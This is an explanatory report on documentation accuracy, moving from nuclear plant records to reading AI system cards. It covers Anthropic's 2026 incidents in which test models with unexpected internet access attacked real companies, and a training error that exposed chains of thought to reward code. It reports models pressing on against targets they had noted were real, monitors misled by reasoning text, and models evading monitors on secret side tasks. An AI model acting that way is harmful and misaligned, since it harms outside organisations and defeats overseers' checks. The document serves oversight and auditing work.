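If checking all the documents takes 10,000 hours, the extra reviews take less time overall as long as they add less than 2.5 hours per change. Reviews are therefore likely to be the better choice where checking requires opening cabinets or digging up pipes.

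At an old plant with many inherited errors, though, extra checks help more than better reviews. If the plant starts with 500 errors, 204 remain after five years with neither change, 191 with better reviews, and 117 with extra checks. Reviews prevent new errors but don't correct those already in the files, so a company that buys a badly documented plant should spend its first few years mainly on checks.

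The model underestimates how many hard-to-find errors build up. If a quarter of new errors are in places that nobody checks, three more accumulate every year. After 20 years there are 60 of them, in addition to about 45 in the places that are checked. If checks find a steady number of errors each year, managers could easily believe that the total is steady too. Changing the method of checking from time to time may reveal some of the hidden errors.

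### Does the paperwork take attention away from the plant?

An experienced engineer may object that filling out change forms takes time away from the equipment. The NRC estimated that each reply to its 1996 letter would take 400 hours, or ten weeks of one person's time. Taylor's figures from the same year suggest that most of the discrepancies found in safety reports were minor. Millstone's staff completed about 70 audits without dealing with the booster pumps, so more forms of the same kind would have made little difference there.

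This is a good argument against treating every document alike, but not against keeping documents accurate. Millstone's operator admitted that it had concentrated on justifying deficiencies instead of correcting them, which also produces paperwork. An organisation can match its effort to the harm an error could do. In a 1992 policy statement that it attached to the 1996 letter, the NRC told operators to replace missing or wrong design information on a timescale that reflected its importance to safety. It did not require them to keep all records in one place or make every record equally quick to find.

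The Day's *NRC finds inadequate documentation in safety inspection at Millstone* (2012) reports that inspectors found the nuclear plant had poorly documented a design weakness in valves that shut off water flow in an emergency. Staff had concluded that the valves would still work. The NRC agreed and recorded a finding at the lowest of its four levels of significance.

In the drift model, suppose that one change in ten affects a document on which someone's life depends. With 3% of changes undocumented and 20% of errors removed each year, six of the 60 standing errors are in these critical documents. Suppose the plant then spends five extra hours reviewing each of the 40 changes a year that affect critical documents, a total of 200 hours, and cuts the share of these changes that it fails to document to 1%. It also checks half of the critical documents every year. Errors in critical documents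 fall from six to 0.8, but the total falls only from 60 to about 55, so a manager judged on the total would see little reason to do this.

People grading changes can misjudge which ones are critical. The type of an overlay at Hatch and a short section of pipe at Millstone may have looked like details. Even the smallest change should therefore get a brief record and a check by someone who knows the connected systems and can send it for a fuller review.

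## Reading a model card or system card as an overseer

Companies that build an AI model into their products, auditors who examine those products and regulators who supervise the developer usually have only the developer's card and perhaps some access to the model. They can still learn a good deal by finding out which version of the model each claim describes, who did the testing, whether safeguards were on, what the card omits and what has changed since publication.

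Anthropic published the *System Card* for its language model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The card is more than 240 pages long, so few readers will check all of it.

### Find the version and the settings

A developer produces many versions of a model before release. Anthropic takes "snapshots" during training and also has a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Under the default rule in its card, results come from the final snapshot with safeguards unless otherwise noted. The exceptions are in sections an overseer is especially likely to read. Some of the troubling behaviour reported in the alignment section, which covers whether the model acts as its developer intends, came from earlier snapshots, and some of the analysis of dangerous capabilities used the helpful-only version. A reader who copies a result into her own report should also record which version produced it.

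A deployer also has to match the card to the model that her software uses. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found the same model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in different places. A short name may later refer to a newer version, so she should record the full name.

Results also depend on settings such as the wording of the instructions, the length of answer allowed and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard reporting, calls on developers to report the benchmark, metric and prompting configuration for each capability, the languages tested, and whether a test used images as well as text. For example, a deployer whose customers write in Polish learns little from a score measured in English.

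Many published models are fine-tuned, which means they are existing models trained further for a narrower task. Training involves chance, so the same recipe can produce a better or worse model each time. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) examined a random sample of 198 cards for such models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Of these cards, 73% reported test results, but only three (1.5%) gave results for more than one training run. Two cards disclosed that the released model was the best of three.

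Those test results may be accurate for the released model, but they mislead someone who plans to repeat the recipe with her own data. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of two points, she should expect to score about 1.7 points lower than the card reports.

### Ask who measured each claim, and how

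A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and readers cannot tell from its name alone what someone measured. For example, Reuel and colleagues traced a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH. The figure was the accuracy on one part of a smaller benchmark, MATH-500, in a collection published by the firm Artificial Analysis.

For models that use tools and take several steps, results also depend on the harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and records what it does. *Rollout Cards* (2026) lists 37 differences in the rules for reporting such results. Of these, 22 affect whether a task counts as a success, and the others affect reported cost or speed. In the clearest cases, two harnesses gave the same model different scores for the same work. Neither score is necessarily false, but a buyer who compares two developers' figures may be comparing scoring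 rules rather than models.

Reuel and colleagues collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Of the entries they examined, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where developers and outsiders had reported on the same thing, the outsiders had supplied the settings in 16.6% of cases and the developers in none. Some settings may be missing because contributors didn't copy them from the original reports into the database, so an overseer should check the original report before concluding that a developer withheld something.

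She should also look for evidence that the model had not seen the test questions during training, because a high score on memorised questions, even if accurately reported, measures recall rather than the ability being tested. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed this overlap. The later Mythos Preview card has a section on the overlap that covers several benchmarks.

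An outside tester's result is stronger evidence than a developer's own, but only if the reader can see it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organisations, and used their results in its overall risk assessment. Because the card gives only the developer's account of what the testers found, a regulator should ask each group for its own report, and ask which version it tested, for how long and with what access.

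### Check whether the safeguards were on

An overseer needs results from tests run both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards, on a helpful-only version, show what the model is capable of, and tests with them show what a user is likely to get. If the helpful-only version cannot help someone make a weapon, the reliability of the safeguards matters less. If it can, the safeguards are the main protection, and the overseer needs to know how often they fail.

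Failure rates are usually measured per attempt, but a user can try many times. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99% of harmful requests. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so this calculation is only an illustration. A card that reports "99% blocked" may be accurate but still mislead overseers about how safe the model is against a persistent user.

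The deployer's product may also lack safeguards that were in place during testing. Some safeguards are trained into the model, but others are separate filters that the developer runs around it. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, a user can leave out the filters and retrain the model to refuse less. A deployer should ask which safeguards the tests included and which of those her product will have.

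### Look for what is missing

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam et al., 2025) examined the cards of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Four people checked each card for 39 items. About 80% of the cards lacked details of the training process, and 74% had no information about evaluation. In addition, 68% did not identify the training data, 96% had nothing on bias, risks and limitations, and 99% listed no unsuitable uses.

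Sometimes the documentation omitted information needed to use the model. In 23% of cases, the model returned labels such as "Label 0" and "Label 1", and the researchers could not tell which one meant "positive". A deployer who guessed wrong would have a product that ran normally but reported complaints as praise.

Larger models have the same problem in a milder form. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most downloaded open-weight models in January 2026. Nearly all had a card, and 75% of the models had safety-specific fields. But Chae and colleagues identified these fields by searching for safety-related keywords, and they warn that many safety sections contain only a general disclaimer, with no test method or observed failure. The cards also rarely gave consistent information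 about whether a developer had trained a model on another model's output, so a deployer cannot tell where its tendency to refuse or comply came from.

Information missing from a card may exist elsewhere. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19% of Chae's sample, but neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found 947 different section names in the documentation they analysed, including 97 for usage information. An auditor should therefore search under other headings, and on the developer's website, before recording an item as missing.

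Redactions are easier for an overseer to notice than omissions. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a paper addressed to a leading AI conference, points out that key sections of the separate risk report on Mythos Preview remain redacted. A regulator can ask to read those sections, but she may not notice that a card has no section on which networks the test computers could reach or whether training scored the model's chain of thought.

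It is safest to treat a blank in a card as "unknown". Some uses may be unsuitable even if the card lists none, and a card that reports no failures may describe a model that nobody tried to make fail. An overseer can ask the developer in writing about each important blank and withhold approval for any use that depends on the answer.

### See what has changed since publication

The day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic added a changelog with four entries. It had corrected two typos in model names and removed a quotation attributed to Mythos Preview that came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. It had also renamed an internal version of a capability index because readers could confuse it with the public one. Lastly, it had corrected its account of the findings from Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had assessed the model's welfare, to match the latest version of the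 group's report.

The quotation was wrong from the start, the account of the outside findings was out of date, and the name of the index was ambiguous. These are familiar documentation errors, and none appears to change the card's conclusions about danger. The Eleos correction still matters for oversight because readers tend to give outside findings extra weight.

A changelog lets an overseer find the decisions that a correction affects. An auditor who cited the Eleos findings on 7 April can see from the changelog entry which two sections to reread, without comparing 240 pages. She can also tell why a colleague's copy contains a quotation that hers lacks. But the entry does not give the old wording of the findings, so she needs a saved copy of the first version to see how much they changed. Anyone who relies on a card should keep a dated copy.

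The four entries cover only errors that somebody noticed within a day, so they don't measure the card's accuracy. A card with no changelog may have had no corrections, or its developer may have changed it without recording the changes. An overseer should think better of a developer for publishing corrections.

A card's changelog also does not record changes to the model. Mamirov and colleagues report that developers rarely update a model's documents to match major updates to its capabilities or safeguards. None of the ten cards that Puhlfürß and colleagues compared explained how the developer would keep the model accurate after release. Developers can also stop disclosing information. According to Wan and colleagues, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power it used for training, but did not in 2025.

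### Separate what outsiders can check from what they must trust

| Claim in a card | What an outsider can do | What she must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a public benchmark | Repeat the test, if she has the same version and settings | That training did not include the questions |
| Finding by an outside group | Read the group's own report | That the group had enough time and access |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Try a sample of requests | How the model behaves without safeguards |
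| Result of an internal test | Compare it with similar tests by outsiders | The result itself |
| Description of the training data | Look for contradictions in other published documents | Nearly all of it |
| Judgement that the overall risk is low | Check whether the published evidence supports it | Any evidence that the developer redacted |

How many of the checks in the middle column an overseer can make depends on their access to the model. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, for defensive work on computer security, so most readers could not repeat even a public benchmark. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards* notes outside evaluations of the model, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute, but concludes that third parties still cannot reproduce the developer's safety claims. Restricting a dangerous model may well be right, but it means that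 a regulator with powers of access has to make the checks that the public can't.

Overseers need to treat a judgement differently from a measurement. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for speeding up AI research, but held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". Outsiders can't rerun that judgement, but they can ask what evidence would have changed it and whether anyone who disagreed put their reasons in writing.

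### Missing information and false information

Most studies of model cards count omissions. The best-known figure for false information comes from Kadasi and colleagues, but their measurements support a much weaker claim than the one in their summary, which states that about 88% of model authors overstate performance.

The 88% refers only to the models left after exclusions. About 60% of the original 500 had reported no score, and Kadasi and colleagues left out others that had used a different measure or failed to run. Between about 130 and 200 models remain, depending on how one reads these exclusions, so the 88% would be roughly 115 to 175 models, or 23% to 35% of the original 500.

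Kadasi and colleagues also could not repeat the developers' own tests, because almost none of the cards gave details of the test data. Instead they ran the models on three standard collections of tweets, Amazon reviews and sentences from financial news, and found that about 88% scored lower than their cards reported. But developers had built many of the 500 models for other languages, including German, Russian, Arabic and Japanese, while the tweets and the financial sentences are in English. A German model's low score on English tweets does not show that its developer exaggerated.

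The study is better evidence that reported scores transfer poorly to new data. On 1,000 Reddit comments, the models' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, averaged 0.41, compared with 0.74 on their model cards. But this gap is hard to interpret because the people who labelled the comments agreed with one another only moderately, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable readings.

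A deployer should therefore test a model on her own data, even if she trusts the card's author. With 200 human-labelled examples, she can estimate an accuracy of around 80% to within about 5.5 percentage points. Yin and colleagues found that people follow a model's advice more often when they have read a higher stated accuracy, so it is worth running the test before anyone in her organisation sees the card's figure.

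Disagreement between reports is another sign that a figure may be wrong. Reuel and colleagues found that when more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, the scores diverged by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings could explain such a gap without anyone having made a mistake. Only about 2% of results had been reported by more than one organisation, so nobody knows whether the rest would diverge as often.

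None of these studies gives a rate of false statements in cards written by people. To measure that rate, researchers would have to repeat each author's test on the same data with the same version, and the cards usually omit details they would need. Omissions can therefore hide false statements. An auditor with limited time should first ask for the details needed to check the important claims.

One quick check is to compare a document's summary with its contents. The abstract of *Evaluation Cards* gives 10 interviews and 101,843 results, while its introduction gives 12 and 101,955. *AI Transparency Atlas* describes a framework of 23 subsections but lists 36. These errors do little harm, but they appear in papers by documentation researchers. The summary of *Model Hubs and Beyond* is a more serious case, because readers who see only the 88% figure will believe something the experiment did not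 show.

### What transparency scores measure

A regulator who supervises many developers may prefer a single score to thousands of pages. Wan and colleagues award a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025.

The latest fall is partly due to a change of method. For 2025, the researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, and companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Some of the fall is real, since some companies stopped disclosing facts they had published before, but the average developer did not necessarily become a third less open in a year.

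Scores also depend on what the scorer values. xAI received 14 out of 100 in the index and about 80% from Mamirov and colleagues in the same month. The index devotes 34 of its 100 points to the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the weight to safety evaluations and critical risks, and used three language models to judge whether public documents covered each topic in detail. A company that writes at length about safety tests but reveals little about its data could score well with Mamirov and colleagues and badly in the index.

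Neither scale tests whether the information is true, so a complete but false card could earn full marks and outscore an honest card with blank sections. An overseer can use the separate indicators to find out whether a company discloses something she needs, but the total score gives her little help in deciding whether to believe it.

A model's popularity is also not a reliable guide to the quality of its documentation. Kadasi and colleagues found that models with fuller cards had more downloads but performed only slightly better. Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between downloads and safety-related keywords among the most popular open-weight models.

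### Cards drafted by language models

Writing a card takes time, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) tests two tools on 48 of the longer cards on Hugging Face. One tool uses a language model to rearrange an existing card under standard headings. The other writes a new card from the documented model's files and research paper.

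The researchers checked the rearranged cards by hand against lists of the facts in the originals. The typical card kept 93.8% of its facts, but the worst kept 47.9%. Although the tool was instructed to add nothing, 147 of 1,440 subsections (about 10%) contained additions or misreadings. These errors were most common under "intended users" and "ethical considerations", where the tool invented audiences or copied its own instructions into the card. In the card for one DeepSeek model, it added broad claims about safety practices.

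Toma and colleagues consider such additions vague and low in risk. That is fair when the addition is an invented audience, but an invented safety practice can make a reader think there is no need to check, as the wrong entry in IMCA's breaker schedule did.

Language models checked the cards written from scratch. They found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards and an average of 1.4 faulty subsections in the rest, which is about 2% of all subsections. The real rate may be higher, because one of the judges had also written the cards and nobody verified the verdicts by hand. About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. Sometimes the sources were inconsistent. For a speech recognition model, the tool correctly copied 80 audio channels from the paper, but the model's configuration file listed 128.

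The generated cards had slightly more gaps than the human-written ones. The empty subsections that Toma and colleagues report add up to 530 for the generated cards and 512 for the originals. The generated cards more often described how developers had prepared their data, but 12 of them left the caveats empty, compared with three of the originals, and 17 left the training data empty, also compared with three. An overseer would probably rather know the caveats and the training data than how the data was prepared.

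The originals were unusually good cards, so this is a demanding comparison. Most models on Hugging Face have much less documentation, and a draft that correctly fills in half of the headings would be better than an empty page.

In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ten language models on a larger set of 2,541 papers, covering both models and datasets. They describe a trade-off between faithfulness to the source and completeness. The best model scored 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness on model cards but omitted 21% of the fields in the reference versions. Giving it more source documents hardly helped.

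The results only partly support a trade-off between faithfulness and completeness. The model with the highest faithfulness score also produced the most complete cards, so a better model can improve on both. Its lead may be inflated, since it had helped build the reference cards and language models scored faithfulness. However, GPT-5-Mini, which came second for faithfulness, filled in only 22% of the fields on model cards, as one would expect if leaving doubtful fields blank improves faithfulness.

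A developer can reduce the danger by having the tool cite a file for every statement and write "insufficient information" where it finds none, as Toma's second tool does. Someone who knows the model should check every number and safety claim against the cited file. Developers should also mark the machine-drafted parts of the card so that auditors know where to look for plausible but invented claims. No tool can recover facts that the developers never wrote down, including many that an overseer most needs.

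### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts its fullest documentation duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before selling the system and to keep it up to date. Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers correct and complete instructions for use, including the system's accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong and stop it.

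These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, began earlier.

| Duty | Start date |
|---|---|
| EU: documentation for newly released general-purpose models, and information for companies that build on them | 2 August 2025 |
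| California: no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | 1 January 2026 |
| EU: high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| EU: high-risk AI in products that already have safety rules, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |

Until the later dates, a European deployer of a high-risk system cannot rely on Article 13 for proper instructions, but she can write the same requirements into her contract with the provider, including a duty to notify her of corrections.

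California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act forbids developers of the largest models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not misstate whether they follow their own published safety framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million from them for each violation. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time does not break the rule. The misattributed quotation in the Mythos Preview card would hardly count as a violation, but a knowingly false account of a biological weapons test could.

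The California law lets developers redact information to protect matters such as trade secrets and public safety. A developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator can then compare the published and full versions, which is not possible if the developer never recorded the information.

Most cards on Hugging Face fall outside these rules. Chae and colleagues point out that the European and Californian duties to disclose safety risks mainly cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California. The EU also exempts many open-source models below its threshold from the general documentation duty. A small company that downloads a sentiment model to sort its customers' complaints usually has no legal right to a complete card, so the results of its own test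 on 200 labelled complaints may be the best documentation it can get.

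## Checking what an AI system is connected to and how it was trained

Readers of a system card usually have to trust the developer's account of its own tests and training. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed two cases in which its staff had not realised that this account was wrong. The company had told models under test that they had no internet access when they did, and its training process had scored reasoning text that the company meant to exclude.

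### A false statement about the internet

In a capture-the-flag exercise, testers hide secret information, the "flag", on a simulated network and ask a model to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic uses these exercises to measure how well its models can attack computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, concerns exercises run with an outside security firm, Irregular. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them with internet access.

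Anthropic started looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems without permission. The six runs made up three incidents, and four of them affected the same organisation. By the time Anthropic disclosed the incidents, it had contacted two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

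Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until that review. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the misconfiguration to Irregular. Anthropic instead described a misunderstanding between the two companies and said it would handle the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

The figure of six in 141,006 counts only the runs in which a model reached a real organisation. It leaves out runs in which the internet was open but the model never used it, so it doesn't show how often Anthropic's prompts were wrong.

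### How the statement misled staff and models

Anthropic ran these exercises without some of the safeguards it ships to customers. It accepts that this is safe only if the environment contains the model. A false belief about the connection therefore made it seem safe to leave those safeguards off and made close monitoring seem less necessary.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A hypothetical random sample of 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had just under a 6% chance of including any of the six. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher, told Nolan that the apparent lack of real-time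 monitoring was concerning.

The prompt is an unusual technical document because the models also read it. If a model is told in the prompt that it has no internet access and then reaches a company's website, it can conclude that the prompt is wrong or that the website is part of the exercise. Testers often make simulated targets look realistic, so a realistic website could be either real or simulated. At Moerdijk, operators who believed a runaway reaction was impossible similarly interpreted the alarms as part of a normal start-up.

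The prompts also did not limit where a model could look for the flag, and in one exercise the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. A model could therefore find out that its target was real and still have no instruction that excluded it.

Anthropic listed several checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Staff at either company could have tested every route to the internet before the exercises began, monitored the logs in real time, or read the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic also thought the models might have behaved differently if they had been told in the prompt that they had internet access or which systems were in scope. Only testing the routes would have exposed the open connection before any model used it.

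### Was it mainly an operational failure?

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developer intends. The models had used an open path rather than breaking out, and had attacked because the exercise required it. But the models differed in how they responded to signs that their targets were real.

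| Model | What it wrote in its chain of thought | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | That its target was a real company | Continued in all four |
| Claude Mythos 5 | That it might be on the real internet, then that it was in a simulation | Continued |
| An internal research model | That its targets were simulated, then that one was real | Stopped |

On 9 September, Anthropic revised its view after a longer investigation. It still believed that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated, but it now also blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness in pursuing the task. The new account is more credible because it is less flattering to Anthropic's models. Anthropic also regretted using what the models had written as grounds for strong claims about what they believed.

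Some of the evidence came from editing what the model could see at chosen points in the Mythos 5 run, then replaying the run from there. These replays help show how much difference a better description would have made.

When investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run on its own, the copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's output had clearly identified only 1% of them as such. The model could recognise the evidence, but earlier parts of the run seem to have affected its interpretation.

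Investigators then added more realistic details just before the model committed itself to a harmful plan. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays with or without these details. When a single plain line identified the host as live on the public internet, the model never took the original harmful step, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

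The position of a warning also mattered. A reminder that only named systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The incident runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a correct sentence at the top of the prompt might have had little effect by the end.

Opus 4.7 continued much less often when investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so the missing statement of scope seems to explain more of its behaviour than of Mythos 5's. The internal research model may have stopped by chance, since it carried on in most replays.

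All these results come from the developer. Its investigators often used one language model to simulate the computer's responses and another to grade the outcome, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large differences between conditions.

A separate incident suggests that correct information is not always enough. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model acted against a real software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the institute and Anthropic published their analyses on 23 October. In the institute's follow-up tests, Mythos 5 often continued after being told that its targets were real people who were not part of the evaluation. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to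 13% for three other models.

Closing the connection would have prevented all the incidents in Irregular's environments no matter how the models behaved, so Anthropic was right to fix the connection first. A correct prompt is a weaker protection because its effect depends on how the model responds to it.

### A search that missed an incident

Anthropic's first review also missed a set of runs in which a model had internet access, because the AI agents it used to find possible cases overlooked them. Staff found these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models and was preparing an independent investigation. The overlooked runs included a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs.

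The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model accidentally made its exercise impossible to complete and tried eight times to quit. When it couldn't, it looked for another way to finish. The designers had apparently not planned for an exercise that broke partway through.

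Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to security. Software first scanned them for traces of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the software flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The first search started from runs that people thought could reach the internet. The second was better designed because it looked for traces of the connections, so it could find runs that nobody had listed. It still relied on Claude to judge millions of transcripts, and an automated reviewer can be misled by what it reads.

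### Reasoning that the reward code could see

The error about training concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a reward function scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt is called an episode. Anthropic tries to keep the chain of thought out of the reward function's input.

A model might write in its chain of thought that it will fake a test result, and then fake it. If the reward function takes the reasoning into account and gives a low score, training may teach the model to stop faking results, or only to stop writing about it. In the second case, an overseer who reads the reasoning finds nothing wrong even though the model still fakes results.

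Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to chains of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved office work, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but the 8% figure is for Mythos Preview.

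Exposing a model's reasoning to the reward code affects training only if the reasoning changes the score. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet has the right total would give the same score whatever the reasoning contained. But in some cases the code with access to the reasoning included preference models, which rate how good a response is and could give a lower score for an open admission of cheating. Anthropic accepts that the error would have put some pressure on the reasoning text, but does not know whether the effect was significant.

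Its tests do not settle the question. In one, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and its performance did not drop. The model was therefore probably not relying on a hidden code in its wording. But the paraphrase only restated what the model wrote, so this test cannot show what the model left out.

In another test, a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. The success rate in runs with long chains of thought rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Exposure and the new model's greater general ability may each have contributed to the increase. Researchers could separate the two effects by training the same model again without the error, but this would be very expensive.

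### What earlier documents had told readers

Anthropic had previously described its reasoning text more favourably. In a 2025 pilot risk report, it announced training changes intended to make reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. A later Anthropic report, published before the 8% error was disclosed, includes the claim "Little significant contamination or Goodhart’s Law risk" in its contents list. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people or a training process aim for a good score on it.

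The error did not prove that claim false. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in April after disclosing the 8%, because the claim was mainly about its alignment tests and it had not trained directly on those tests. But readers of the earlier report had judged the claim without knowing about a relevant exposure.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, gave a partial warning. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the card disclosed a separate error that had exposed less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. A reader could reasonably have concluded that exposure was tiny and that Anthropic had dealt with it, but the second error was also present in that model's training.

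Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after finding the first error. It also points to Claude Opus 4, whose reasoning was exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid exposing it. Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error should have taken one person a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable check would have taken a couple of weeks. It admits that its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic is speculation, so these estimates are informed guesses.

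Redwood acknowledges that Anthropic's case that Mythos Preview posed little risk did not rely much on monitoring the model's reasoning, so preventing exposure was not a top priority. Redwood does not consider the errors representative of Anthropic's safety work. It also guesses that accidental exposure is not the main reason Anthropic's models seem to reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's.

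The April report supports this concession. In it, Anthropic expressed little confidence that any leading model's reasoning text completely and accurately shows how the model reasons. Anthropic relied on the narrower claim that a model that needs written steps to solve a hard problem probably cannot leave them out and still benefit from them.

People may rely more on reasoning text once they have a practical question to answer. In September, Anthropic's investigators trusted the chain of thought and the models' answers to follow-up questions more than the other methods they used. They also found that new reasoning monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's text would have led them to classify the environment as simulated. Nobody has shown that exposure in training caused this, and Mythos 5 is a later model than Mythos Preview. But the result shows how a misleading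 chain of thought can cause a check that depends on it to fail.

### How many episodes to audit

Redwood suggests that an auditor could have found the 8% error by inspecting exactly what the reward function received in 100 random episodes. The earlier formula for sampling drawings, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, gives the chance that such an audit includes at least one faulty episode.

| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 random episodes include one | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
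|---|---|---|
| 8% | Over 99.9% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | About 300 |
| 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

An audit of 100 episodes would therefore almost certainly have included at least one example of the larger error, and probably about eight, but it would nearly always have missed the smaller error.

The auditor also has to recognise the error when she sees it. Redwood's estimate is conditional on this, because someone who doesn't know the reasoning must stay hidden may see it in the input and not realise anything is wrong. If she recognised only one in ten of the episodes where the reasoning was exposed, her chance of catching the 8% error in 100 episodes would fall to about 55%.

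When a fault is rare overall but concentrated in one stage of training, she can sample from that stage. Suppose 0.01% of all episodes were exposed, all of them in the last 1% of training. The rate in that last part would be 1%, so about 300 random episodes from it would give her a 95% chance of finding the error, instead of 30,000 from the whole run. Redwood suggests checking the end of training separately because it may influence the model particularly strongly.

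### Sample by environment

Exposed episodes cluster by environment, much as errors cluster in certain drawings, because episodes from one environment usually share the same reward code. If one is exposed, the others probably are too. Anthropic's larger error occurred in only three areas, so an auditor who read 10,000 coding episodes from other areas would not have found it.

Suppose a developer uses 100 environments equally often and eight of them expose every chain of thought. An auditor who reads ten episodes from each of ten random environments has about a 58% chance of finding the error. If she instead reads one episode from each of the 100 environments, she still reads 100 episodes, but her sample is certain to include the error.

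Sampling by environment helps even more when the faulty environment is rarely used. Suppose there are 1,000 environments, and the only faulty one produces one episode in 10,000. She would need about 30,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of including one from the faulty environment, but taking one from each environment would guarantee it with only 1,000. If the fault affected half of that environment's episodes, taking five from each environment, or 5,000 in total, would give a 97% chance of including an affected episode.

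This works only if the list of environments is complete and the code for each one stays the same. If someone edits an environment during training, it needs to be checked again, just as a modified pump needs a revised drawing. An auditor should also include some episodes chosen purely at random, in case an environment is missing from the list.

### Test each connection from inside

Anthropic has adopted some of the checks that these cases call for, while others are still proposals.

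| Check | In use, according to Anthropic | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
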